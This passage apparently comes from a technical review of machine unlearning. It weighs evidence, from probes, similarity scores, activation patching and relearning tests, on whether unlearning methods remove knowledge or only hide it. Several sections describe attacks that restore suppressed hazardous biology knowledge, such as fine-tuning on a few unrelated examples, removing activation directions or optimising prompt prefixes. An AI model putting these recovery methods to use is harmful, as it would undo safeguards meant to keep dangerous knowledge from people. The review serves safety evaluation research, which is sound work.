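These examples prove that uniform outputs are compatible with full retention, but not that entropy maximisation leaves knowledge behind. Someone has to choose the weights of the two-activation model by hand, and head distillation preserves the earlier layers because the researchers froze them. Most unlearning methods train many layers. A developer could reasonably reply that gradient descent, with all the weights free to move, may rarely reach such contrived solutions.

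Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, offer some support for this reply. They trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained the networks to stop outputting one feature. They scored detection of that feature from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect. When they froze the compressing layer, detection at the output fell to 0.505, but restoring a single bias to its old value raised it to 0.815. When they let the compressing layer train at the same rate as the rest, restoring the bias gave only 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

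Training on the other 15 outputs alone could weaken the feature, because the feature interfered with those outputs in the small hidden layer. So ordinary training can remove much of what a frozen layer would have kept. This effect may be weaker in a large language model, where a few thousand hazardous facts take up a tiny share of the capacity.

Even in the small networks, more flexible predictors than the linear probe still found some information about the feature. The weights that encoded it had shrunk in length from 0.2 to 0.0023. Similarly, in the one-parameter model, later training made the trace hard to see but did not erase it.

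Output-based training may also leave some information intact. The gradient of any loss computed from the output probabilities reaches the activations through the final layer, so it is zero along any direction that layer ignores, apart from the effect of rescaling the activations. If part of a fact lies in such a direction, the forget loss does not directly act on it. Training may still change it as a side effect of other updates, as happened in the small networks.

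Jeon and colleagues' other results suggest that full training sometimes stops at such a solution. They gave several unlearned image classifiers a new, randomly initialised last layer and trained only that layer, on 2% of the data. Two of the unlearning methods were random labelling, which trains a model to give random labels to the forgotten images, and SALUN, which does the same but changes only selected weights. Networks unlearned by these methods reached over 82% accuracy on the forgotten class, compared with at most 41% for the network that had never seen that class. Both methods could change weights in the earlier layers. Random labels average out to a uniform target, although a network can also memorise them one by one.

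Rosati and colleagues add that solutions that remove the information equally well can still differ in how fast further training restores the ability. Researchers have to examine a language model's activations and weights to find out which solution a given method reaches in that model.

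## Reading residual knowledge from activations

A model that answers forbidden questions with a flat distribution may still compute the answers in its middle layers. To check, researchers use a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen label from the main model's activations. They freeze the main model, run inputs through it, and record the activations at one layer. They train the probe on some of these recordings and test it on recordings from other inputs. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum.

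### An adversary at chance

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried to remove information from activations by training a network against a probe. The network read tweets and predicted whether their sentiment was positive or negative. A second network, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race from the same activations, using labels inferred from dialect and location. The part of the network that produced the activations (the encoder) trained to minimise

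sentiment loss − adversary's loss

so it did better when the adversary did worse. Both labels were balanced, which puts chance at 50%.

The adversary's accuracy soon dropped to about 50% and stayed there, and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier with the same architecture on the same data, which scored 56.0%. With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error is half a percentage point, so luck can't explain the difference. A classifier reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Across four combinations of task and attribute, fresh classifiers scored between 56.0% and 63.1%.

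Adversarial training reduced the accuracy with which a new classifier could predict race from 64.5% to 56.0%. By the formula 1 − h(a), the activations carry at least 0.06 bits about race at the first accuracy and at least 0.01 bits at the second. The encoder had learned to defeat one adversary, which had to keep adjusting as the encoder changed, whereas a new classifier trains on a fixed encoder. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversary's loss, and several adversaries at once, all of which reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. If a probe used during unlearning can't recover the knowledge afterward, that is therefore poor evidence that the unlearning worked.

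### What a successful probe may have learned

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it may also succeed by learning the answers from those examples instead of reading them from the model. One control is to train the same probe on the retrained reference. Its accuracy there comes from its own training or from general features that any such model has. For factual knowledge, the test facts should also be independent of the training facts. If the probe's training data includes the fact that an author lives in Seoul, a correct answer about the author's nationality shows little about what the model retains.

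Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, show how much the first control matters. They made image classifiers forget whole classes, froze every layer but the last, and trained a new last layer on the full dataset, including labelled images of the forgotten classes. The table gives the accuracy of these probes on the forgotten classes, where the unlearned networks themselves scored between 0% and 5.5%.

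| Network | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Retrained reference | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| Gradient difference | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |

SCRUB trains a network to disagree with its original self on the forgotten images and agree with it on the rest. On CIFAR-10, a probe of the SCRUB network's activations scores 74.8%, compared with 77.4% for a network never trained on the forgotten class, so the 74.8% doesn't show that SCRUB failed to forget. Features learned from cars and ships also help to recognise aeroplanes, and the probe needs only some labelled aeroplanes to use them.

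Random labelling, the closest of the three methods to training for uniform outputs, left clear residue on CIFAR-10 when compared with this control, scoring about 15 percentage points above the reference. On one class of CIFAR-100, none of the three methods left clear residue, because the reference itself scored highest. On 20 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, all three scored at least 24 points above the reference.

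Probe scores from different studies aren't comparable, even on the same task. *Erased, but Not Gone* also made ResNet-18 networks forget a CIFAR-10 class, but its linear probe scored 45.1% on the retrained reference, compared with 77.4% in the other study. The probe's training and the choice of class can change the score a lot, so only the difference from the reference under the same probe is very informative.

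### How the classifiers forgot

Gao and colleagues also investigated how the probe could still succeed after output accuracy fell to zero. Late in a classifier's training, the activations for each class cluster tightly around their average, and the last layer's weights for that class point towards that average. After unlearning, this alignment persisted for the retained classes, but the forgotten class's weights had turned away from its average, even though its activations often remained clustered. During random labelling on CIFAR-10, output accuracy on the forgotten class dropped to zero within the first few updates, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

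They prove a version of this for an idealised network whose class averages are evenly spaced and stay fixed during unlearning. Under a gradient-ascent objective, the best last-layer weights for the forgotten class point in the opposite direction from its average. Real training can also move the averages, so the proof explains how a network can forget only at the output but doesn't show that it must.

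When Gao and colleagues trained only the last layer on random labels, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class was 0%, the same as when they trained the whole network, and accuracy on the other classes was slightly higher (93.4% against 92.9%). They then constrained the last layer by setting its weights for each class equal to that class's average activations. With this constraint, random labelling lowered accuracy on the forgotten class only from 94.0% to 80.7%. This is good evidence that most of the apparent forgetting in the unconstrained network came from the last layer.

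With the same constraint, the UNSIR method reduced the output to 12.9% and the probe to 31.2%. The probe reached 77.4% on the retrained reference, so the UNSIR network represented the class worse than a network that had never seen it.

### Similarity to retrained networks

Another approach skips the labels and compares activations directly. *Erased, but Not Gone* does this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a set of n images, it takes every pair of images and computes how similar a network's activations for the two are, which gives an n × n table. If X and Y hold the activations of two networks, one row per image and with the averages subtracted, the tables are XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and

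CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

The numerator multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the results. CKA is 1 when the tables are identical apart from a scale factor, and reordering the neurons doesn't affect it. The study trained ten retrained networks to see how much they differ from one another. On images of the forgotten class, the similarity between pairs mostly fell between 0.777 and 0.836, and a further retrained network averaged 0.800.

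SCRUB reached 0% accuracy on the forgotten class, but by this measure it made the network less similar to the retrained ones. The original network, which had forgotten nothing, had a similarity of 0.580, compared with 0.517 after SCRUB.

Other measurements suggest that SCRUB removed the class, although the similarity alone would suggest that SCRUB only hid it. The table compares the similarity with the linear probe from the same study and an index from Jeon and colleagues, who ran SCRUB on the same kind of network and dataset.

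| Measure on CIFAR-10, one class | Original | Retrained | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to retrained networks | 0.580 | 0.800 | 0.517 |
| Linear probe on the forgotten class | 98.2% | 45.1% | 46.0% |
| Information Difference Index | 1 | 0 | −0.056 |

Gao and colleagues also found that a probe could recover the class from SCRUB's activations about as well as from those of a network that never saw it. The low similarity therefore shows that SCRUB's activations differ from a retrained network's, not that they contain more information about the class. Similarity and probe accuracy are only loosely related. The Amnesiac method, for example, had a similarity of just 0.087 and a probe accuracy of 74.7%.

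The study treats its test as one-sided. A similarity outside the range for retrained networks shows that the unlearned network differs from them, but a similarity inside the range doesn't certify forgetting. Any difference, whatever its cause, is a failure for someone who wants proof that unlearning reproduced retraining, but for someone worried about hazardous knowledge, it matters only if it carries that knowledge.

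### The Information Difference Index

The index in the table's last row is an attempt to measure what the activations reveal at every depth of the network. Jeon and colleagues define a label Y that is 1 if an image belongs to the forgotten class and 0 otherwise. For each layer ℓ, they estimate the mutual information I(Z_ℓ; Y) between the activations there and the label. They do this for the unlearned network (u), the retrained one (r) and the original (o), and compute

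IDI = Σ [I(Z_ℓ⁽ᵘ⁾; Y) − I(Z_ℓ⁽ʳ⁾; Y)] / Σ [I(Z_ℓ⁽ᵒ⁾; Y) − I(Z_ℓ⁽ʳ⁾; Y)]

where both sums run over the layers. A network that matches the retrained one scores 0, and one that matches the original scores 1. Head distillation scores 1, because it retrains only the last layer.

The index estimates the information at a layer by freezing the network up to that point and training a fresh copy of the remaining layers to predict the label from the activations. Shannon information about the label should hardly depend on the original network's training, since the image determines its class and the first few layers of even an untrained network preserve most of the image. The index measures something closer to usable information, meaning what the fresh layers can learn to extract. At early layers, the fresh copy is almost a complete network, so it can learn the class from scratch. Subtracting the retrained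 network's score removes much of this effect.

On CIFAR-10, random labelling had an index of 0.830 and its variant SALUN had 0.936, although both had nearly perfect forgetting scores at the output. When the task was instead to forget five classes of ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, SALUN's index fell to 0.343 and SCRUB's rose from −0.056 to 0.517.

An index of zero is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula sums differences across layers, and positive and negative differences can cancel. A network with 0.1 bits more than the reference at one layer and 0.1 bits less at another scores the same as one that matches the reference everywhere. Reporting the value for each layer, as Jeon and colleagues do in their graphs, avoids this problem.

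### Decoders that write out answers

Facts allow a cleaner test than image classes because a question about when an organisation was founded doesn't contain the year, whereas a picture of an aeroplane shows the aeroplane. As in Deeb and Roger's retraining test, a probe that beats chance on facts unrelated to its training data must have got them from the model.

Most probes on language models choose between a few labels. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh and colleagues train a probe that writes. They take the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, attach a copy of it to an earlier layer, and train the copy on 80% of the forget-set questions. The training minimises the average of

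−Σ log P(aₜ | activations for the question and the answer so far)

where aₜ is the t-th token of the true answer. They then let this decoder generate answers to the other 20% of the questions.

On TOFU, nearly all the unlearning methods tested leaked more through these hidden-layer decoders than through the model's own output. On the news articles in MUSE, some methods almost stopped the model from reproducing passages word for word, but the decoders still recovered a good deal of the text.

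Li and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer to pick the right multiple-choice option, and these recovered little from a model unlearned with RMU, the method that scrambles activations. The RMU model also scores lower on WMDP's biology questions (31.2%) than models unlearned with NPO (42.5%) or its variant SimNPO (41.6%). But when Reisizadeh and colleagues rewrote these questions to require free-form answers, their decoders recovered substantially more from the RMU model than from the other two. A linear probe on option letters works only if the activations separate A from B at one position in the text, and scrambling can prevent that without removing the content of the answer.

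These experiments lack the controls needed to determine how much knowledge the models had kept. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no decoder trained on a reference model that was retrained without the forget set. The TOFU forget set has 20 questions about each of 20 authors. If the 80% split was random by question, the decoder trained on about 16 answers about each author and was tested on the other four, which come from the same invented biography. The decoder for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model also has about 131 million weights, enough to learn a lot about how answers in the dataset usually look.

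One of their examples shows how hard it is to rule out guessing. The question, based on a news article, asks in which year a comedian hosted the stag party of Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders on layer 28 of all three gave the correct year, 2005. The decoders' answers may reflect hidden knowledge of the article, but a model that had never read it might also have produced 2005, because newspapers around the world covered the couple's civil partnership that year.

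### Training against the decoders

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), that trains the model to defeat such decoders. It minimises

forget loss + α · retain loss − (β / number of probed layers) · decoder loss

The decoder loss is the total loss of decoders on four chosen layers, each trained to extract as much knowledge as it can. This loss has a minus sign in the objective, so the model is rewarded when the decoders fail. The forget loss comes from NPO. The extra training adds about two hours to runs that otherwise take one or two hours.

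In principle, this objective stops rewarding changes to the model once decoders of this kind can read nothing useful from its activations. A decoder can always ignore the activations, so the best decoder never does worse than one that ignores them. Once the best decoder's loss reaches that level, further training can't raise it. This argument requires the decoders to be optimal at every step, but in practice they have to catch up with a changing model, as Elazar and Goldberg's adversary did.

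The gains at the output were modest. On TOFU, a score for answers that imply the true one fell from 26.7 before unlearning to 18.6 with NPO and 13.0 with PARS. Scoring only the most revealing of 64 sampled answers gave 84.3 before unlearning, 75.9 with NPO and 73.7 with PARS. The paper's introduction describes the first result as perfect forgetting and the second as an 82.7% reduction, but its detailed results support neither description.

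One reason to worry about PARS is its score on a membership test, which measures the probability a model assigns to the least likely tokens of a text targeted for unlearning, in standard deviations from what would be typical at that position. The average was −1.8 before unlearning, between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods, and −104.6 for PARS. Such an extreme score suggests over-unlearning, which can itself reveal what the developer removed, although Reisizadeh and colleagues count lower scores as better.

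### Information shared with the original model

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* adds the original model to the comparison. Its label Y is whether a text was in the forget set, and B and U are the final-layer activations that the text produces in the original and the unlearned model. Each model's information about Y splits into a part that it alone has and a part that both share:

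I(Y; B) = unique to the original + shared

I(Y; U) = unique to the unlearned model + shared

The shared part is the audit's residual knowledge. To estimate it, the researchers train one linear probe on each model to predict Y and penalise the two probes for disagreeing. The estimate is the entropy of Y minus the probes' average loss. On TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the results were:

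| Method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The retrained model's near-zero value provides a control that the decoder experiments lack. The estimate also predicted how successfully fine-tuning recovered the forgotten material, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 across three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for an output-based membership test.

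The audit's estimate is a lower bound, as the audit points out elsewhere, so a value approaching zero can't certify that the knowledge is gone, even though the audit describes it as a potential certificate. RMU's 0.08 bits show that two agreeing linear probes found little. A better method of reading the activations might find more, and the decoder results for RMU suggest that this is a real possibility.

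The label Y is another limitation, because it records whether a question concerns a forgotten author, not what the answer is. A model might recognise that a question concerns a forgotten author without knowing the answer, and entropy-maximised models probably would. Their final activations have to produce flat outputs for forgotten authors and normal ones for everyone else, so a probe should be able to tell the two groups apart. The original model's activations also distinguish the groups, so the audit would count this information as shared, and therefore as residual knowledge, even if unlearning had created the difference and every answer was gone.

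The method works on TOFU because the forgotten and retained authors are otherwise alike. It would have trouble with hazardous knowledge, since any competent model can tell a virology paper from a recipe, whether or not it trained on either.

The same paper has one result that bears directly on output uncertainty. It tries to make an RMU model safer by refusing questions that look risky. With p₁ and p₂ as the two probes' probabilities that a question belongs to the forget set, the risk score is

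½ (p₁ + p₂) · (1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

which is high only if both probabilities are high and close together. For one forgotten author, the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.85, giving a risk of 0.82. For another they were 0.95 and 0.17, giving 0.12. Refusing the riskiest questions raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. Refusing the questions on which the model's output had the highest entropy raised it only to 0.77. In this model, then, output entropy was a weaker guide than the activations to where unlearning had failed.

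### Activation patching, step by step

All the probes so far require training, so they can learn the task themselves. Activation patching avoids this by reading the activations with a model that already has the knowledge. Researchers copy activations from one model into another at a chosen layer, let the second model finish its computation, and see how its answer changes.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) turns this into a number, the Unlearning Depth Score, which ranked first in the paper's comparison of 20 metrics. Computing the score requires three models: the full model trained on everything, the retrained reference, and the unlearned model. The procedure for one question is as follows.

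1. Feed the question and its true answer to the full model, and record the log-probability it gives to each token of the key phrase in the answer, such as a name or a book title.
2. Run the same text through the retrained reference. At one layer, copy its activations into the full model at the positions that predict the key phrase, and let the full model's later layers finish. Record how far the average log-probability falls. Call this drop Δ₁, and repeat for every layer.
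3. Keep only the layers where Δ₁ is above 0.05. At these layers, the full model has something that the reference lacks.
4. Repeat the copying with the unlearned model in place of the reference, and call the drop Δ₂.
5. At each layer, divide Δ₂ by Δ₁ and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Average these ratios over the layers, weighted by Δ₁.

If unlearning removed the fact, the unlearned model's activations should be as useless to the full model as the reference's are, and the score is 1. If the full model can still read the fact from them, Δ₂ is near zero and so is the score. The paper gives figures for a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, where the key phrase was "historical fiction":

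| Layer | Δ₁ (retrained) | Δ₂ (unlearned) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

The weighted average over these five layers is 0.862 / 4.249 = 0.20, or 0.209 with the layers in between included. About four fifths of the full model's knowledge of the phrase was therefore still readable. The logit lens, which uses a fixed output matrix, gave 0.801 for the same example, close to complete erasure. Unlearning had apparently shifted the activations into a form that the full model's later layers could decode but the output matrix couldn't.

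Lee and colleagues checked the scale on models that had trained on only part of the forget set. Models trained without half of it scored between 0.46 and 0.50, and those trained without a tenth scored between 0.10 and 0.15. An unlearned model's overall score can hide large differences between types of question. One model trained to say "I don't know" kept most of the knowledge almost intact. It scored 0.076 overall, with 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and less than 0.05 on questions with other kinds of answer, such as names and titles.

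Other methods unlearned more deeply. NPO scored 0.62 and RMU 0.67, in configurations that Lee and colleagues had selected without using the score. They tested eight methods, all on TOFU, and none of the eight trains the model to produce uniform outputs.

A low score is strong evidence of retention, because the test doesn't train the full model's later layers. A high score is less conclusive, because it shows only that those layers, which were trained on the full model's own activations, can't use the unlearned model's. Information in an unfamiliar form would count as erased. The patch also covers only the positions that predict the answer, so the later layers can still attend to the full model's own activations for the question. This is probably why patching the earliest layers often has no measurable effect, in which case the score leaves those layers out.

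Patching requires a retrained reference model to set the top of the scale, and no developer has one for a large model's original training data. Lee and colleagues suggest using Δ₂ alone when there is no reference. Using Δ₂ alone gave almost the same ranking of 150 unlearned models as the full score (a rank correlation of 0.994), but it can't show whether the best of them has unlearned enough.

### When the probe finds nothing

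When a probe fails to recover an answer from activations, this rules out recovery only by probes of the same kind. Suppose two activations, r₁ and r₂, are each +1 or −1 at random, and the right answer is 1948 if they have the same sign and 1949 if they differ. Neither activation alone is correlated with the year. A linear probe trained in the usual way ends up with weights of zero and guesses, while a probe that multiplies the two activations is right every time. Linear probes recovered little from models unlearned with RMU, but decoders recovered much more, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside constructed examples.

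Even a perfect method for reading activations is limited to the inputs that someone tries. Many networks contain neurons that compute max(0, w·x + b), where x is the input from the layer below, and pass on the result multiplied by a vector of outgoing weights v. If w·x + b is negative for every question in the test, the neuron outputs zero, and v has no effect on later activations. Every probe, similarity score and patching experiment on those questions would then give the same result whether v encoded a forbidden fact or random numbers, but a different prompt might turn the neuron on.

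None of these experiments looked for knowledge stored in this way. The Unlearning Depth Score varies between question types, but those questions involve different facts, so the variation doesn't show a single fact that only some prompts retrieve. The nearest evidence comes from outputs, where irrelevant Hindi text restored many of the answers that Jang and colleagues' ELM model had seemed to lose. A probe on the plain questions might have found the missing answers, or the Hindi text might have engaged weights that the plain questions did not. Someone who has the weights doesn't need to guess the right prompt, because they can change the weights directly.

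## Recovering knowledge by changing the weights

A relearning test trains an unlearned model further and checks whether the forgotten answers come back. Their return alone proves little, because the test could have taught them to the model from scratch. Some researchers therefore measure how quickly the answers return, expecting a hidden fact to come back sooner than the model could learn a new one. Deeb and Roger point out that this speed test lacks a reliable baseline, since nobody knows how many training steps a model without the knowledge would need. Some unlearning methods are also designed to slow further training on a subject, so they could pass the speed test without removing any knowledge.

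### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger instead propose randomly splitting the facts to be unlearned into two groups, T and V. The developer applies unlearning to both. A tester then trains the resulting model on T alone and measures its accuracy on V. The facts must be independent. For example, learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that the game Pac-Man came out in 1980.

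If unlearning erased both groups, training on T teaches the model T again, but accuracy on V stays near chance because the answers to V are in neither the weights nor the training data. If unlearning left the facts in place and taught the model to suppress them, training on T works against the suppression. Where the same suppression covers V, the answers to V come back too. Since the training data doesn't contain those answers, high accuracy on V must come from the weights, so the mutual information between the weights and the answers can't be zero.

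Low accuracy on V is weaker evidence because training on T is only one attack, and a developer wants to know how well the best possible attack on the weights would do. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that training on T could fail if each fact were hidden in a different place in the weights, because undoing the suppression of T would then leave V hidden.

### Results for facts learned in pretraining

They ran the test mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using four datasets.

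| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | General-knowledge questions, grouped into categories with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without those that test skills or overlap | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Random years of birth for randomly generated names | Fine-tuning |

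Filtering WMDP left 785 of its 3,260 questions, enough for five groups of 157. Every dataset used groups of this size, four for retraining (628 questions) and one for testing.

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning by gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. They used plain sentences for unlearning, then four-option questions for retraining and testing. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%. Training on incorrect answers uses one text for each wrong option. A model that fitted those texts perfectly would divide its probability evenly among the three wrong options, so this method is the closest of the three to entropy maximisation.

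Their measure of what came back is

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining)

It is important to retrain the original model as well, because practice with the question format can raise any model's score. On the three pretrained datasets, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. With two runs of 157 test questions, each accuracy has a statistical uncertainty of at most about 5.5 percentage points.

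The ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing scores 25%. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, the recovery rate would be 88%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores would lower the rate to 81%, so the unlearned model would still have most of the original's lead over chance.

On Years, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%, and retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material. The need to preserve other abilities, which limits how strongly developers can apply unlearning, therefore doesn't fully explain the recovery.

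They also checked that the test can find knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, which brought its accuracy to 98%. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays dropped to 35%, although the facts had to be intact in the frozen layers. The model still scored 82% on other people's birthdays, so it was suppressing particular people's dates and not the whole subject. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays raised accuracy on the remaining suppressed ones to 83%.

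### Facts added by fine-tuning

When all the layers were free to change, the recovery rate for the birthdays was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers. A model that never saw the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods may have left little to recover. The birthdays may instead have remained in the weights, hidden too well for the test to recover them. The frozen-layer experiment makes that less likely, because the test did recover birthdays that gradient difference had suppressed in that experiment.

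This contrast between pretrained and fine-tuned facts rests on one fine-tuned dataset and depends on a correction to it. An earlier version accidentally gave some names two birthdays, and retraining recovered the information after unlearning. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of the information for the same two methods.

Some researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, unlearning may look more thorough on TOFU, where models learn about invented authors through fine-tuning, than it would for hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

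A related difference appears in models that take both images and text. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones. The two models tested had learned the real subjects in pretraining, and the researchers added the invented ones by fine-tuning. Under unlearning with NPO, accuracy on the invented subjects collapsed within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some barely worked or ruined the model.

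Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why pretrained knowledge should be harder to unlearn. A developer who added a fact by fine-tuning can in principle return to the earlier weights and lose nothing that the model knew before. Pretrained knowledge offers no such earlier state. Suppose the model's score on the target must fall by γ, and that this score can change by at most K for each unit of distance the weights move. The weights must then move at least γ/K. If each movement also harms the model's other knowledge in proportion to the square of the distance, the loss is at least

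μγ² / 2K² − ε₀γ / K

where μ sets how steep the harm is and ε₀ limits how fast the other knowledge could improve instead. The result is positive when ε₀ is small enough.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that moving the weights in any direction causes some harm. Achille and colleagues, however, started from the observation that many weights in a network can change with little effect on the loss. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and that the result is conditional on it.

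Their experiments measured only answers and did not test relearning. A quick collapse shows that a fact is easy to suppress at the output, which could happen whether or not the weights still hold it. They also used low-rank adapters both to add the invented facts and to unlearn them, which may have made those facts unusually easy to undo.

### Ten unrelated examples

Other relearning tests use so little training data, or data so far from the forgotten subject, that it could hardly teach the answers. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, applied several such tests to Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning. For comparison, they trained another version only to refuse questions on these subjects.

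| Accuracy on WMDP biology | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attempt at recovery | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After training on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After training on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After removing certain directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| After deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

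Training on ten examples from the retain set, which shares no material with the forget set, restored 92% of the accuracy the RMU model had lost. The refusal-trained model regained 80% and the NPO model 66%. With a thousand examples, all three recovered fully. On this test, RMU, which is meant to remove knowledge, was easier to undo than training that only teaches a model to decline. NPO was the hardest to undo, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU had lowered it to 57.1%.

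If the RMU model's errors were evenly spread, its top choices carried about 11 bits of information about the 1,273 answers before retraining and about 550 bits afterwards. Ten general biology texts are long enough to contain 550 bits, but they are very unlikely to contain that particular information about the answers.

The training data can be even further from biology. In 2026 tests on unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, training on school-level maths problems raised an RMU model's score on the biology questions from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% before unlearning. Its MMLU score fell by about 3 points, so the model hadn't simply become better at answering questions. For a gradient-difference model, the biology score rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its MMLU score also rose from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had damaged that model's general abilities, which the maths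 training may have restored. A model trained to say that it doesn't know recovered only 5 points.

### Related text and what it brings back

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied how closely training text has to relate to forgotten knowledge to recover it. They retrained unlearned models on public background material about topics from 15 WMDP questions, after checking that it contained no direct answer to any test question. GPT-4 then graded the models' written answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered this to 1.67, and retraining raised it to 5.2. With NPO, the score was 1 after unlearning and 5.08 after retraining.

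These scores aren't accuracies, and a grader may give a high score to a fluent but wrong answer. Since unlearned models often write gibberish, part of the gain could come from restored fluency.

Invented facts allow a cleaner check, because a model could hardly guess them. After a model had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors, Hu and colleagues retrained it on questions that never mentioned one author's book *Le Petit Sultan*. When given another of his books and asked for a second title, the retrained model completed the answer with *Le Petit Sultan*, as the original model had. Across their tests with TOFU and with the Harry Potter books, retraining recovered the missing name or title more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after longer unlearning. On TOFU, success fell after about 40 steps of retraining.

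Hu and colleagues explain the recovery with a small experiment on lists of first names. The lists often contained "Anthony" followed by "Mark", and unlearning stopped the model from producing the pair. They then retrained the model on text that broke off at "Anthony". This text contained no examples of "Mark", yet "Mark" became more likely after "Anthony" again. Unlearning had made each name improbable without fully breaking the association between them. Stronger associations were easier to recover. After 17 steps of retraining, the model produced the pair in every test if it had occurred seven times in each list, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once.

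Related text also worked better than unrelated text. English text ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair 100% of the time, lists of women's names 20% and gibberish 9%. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark in which the forget and retain material overlap, gives similar results for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. Even barely relevant text made the answers more like those from before unlearning, and closely related text had a larger effect.

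Retraining doesn't always recover the forgotten knowledge. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), some retrained models instead begin to avoid the forgotten subject, even when the prompt supplies the context. A developer who saw only this outcome could mistake it for successful removal.

### What retraining might teach

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that retraining can improve scores on facts a model never knew. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it had never seen those answers. The questions must contain patterns that help a model pick the right option without knowing the fact.

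WMDP has the same weakness. *Deep Ignorance* found that three models could answer 405 of the 1,273 biology questions from the options alone. A model that got those right and guessed the rest would score about 49% without knowing the hazardous facts. An unlearned model that writes gibberish can't use patterns in the options, and a little retraining may restore that ability. The RMU model's 61.6% is well above 49%, but the NPO model's 52.7% is close enough to leave doubt about how much biology knowledge it recovered.

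The best answer to the objection is a control model that truly lacks the knowledge. Deeb and Roger had one for the birthdays, and its score of 31.2% shows that retraining teaches little there. They had no such control for the pretrained facts and relied instead on removing related questions. The original model, used in the denominator of the recovery rate, can't serve as this control because it shows how a model that already has the knowledge responds to retraining.

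Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much information a test could have put into the model. Their example is another test by Łucki and colleagues, which optimised a 100-token prompt prefix and left the weights alone. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the prefix can hold up to 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that 55% accuracy on the biology questions requires about 1,430 bits. That estimate is too high, because top choices that are right 55% of the time carry only about 370 bits about the answers, which a prefix could easily hold.

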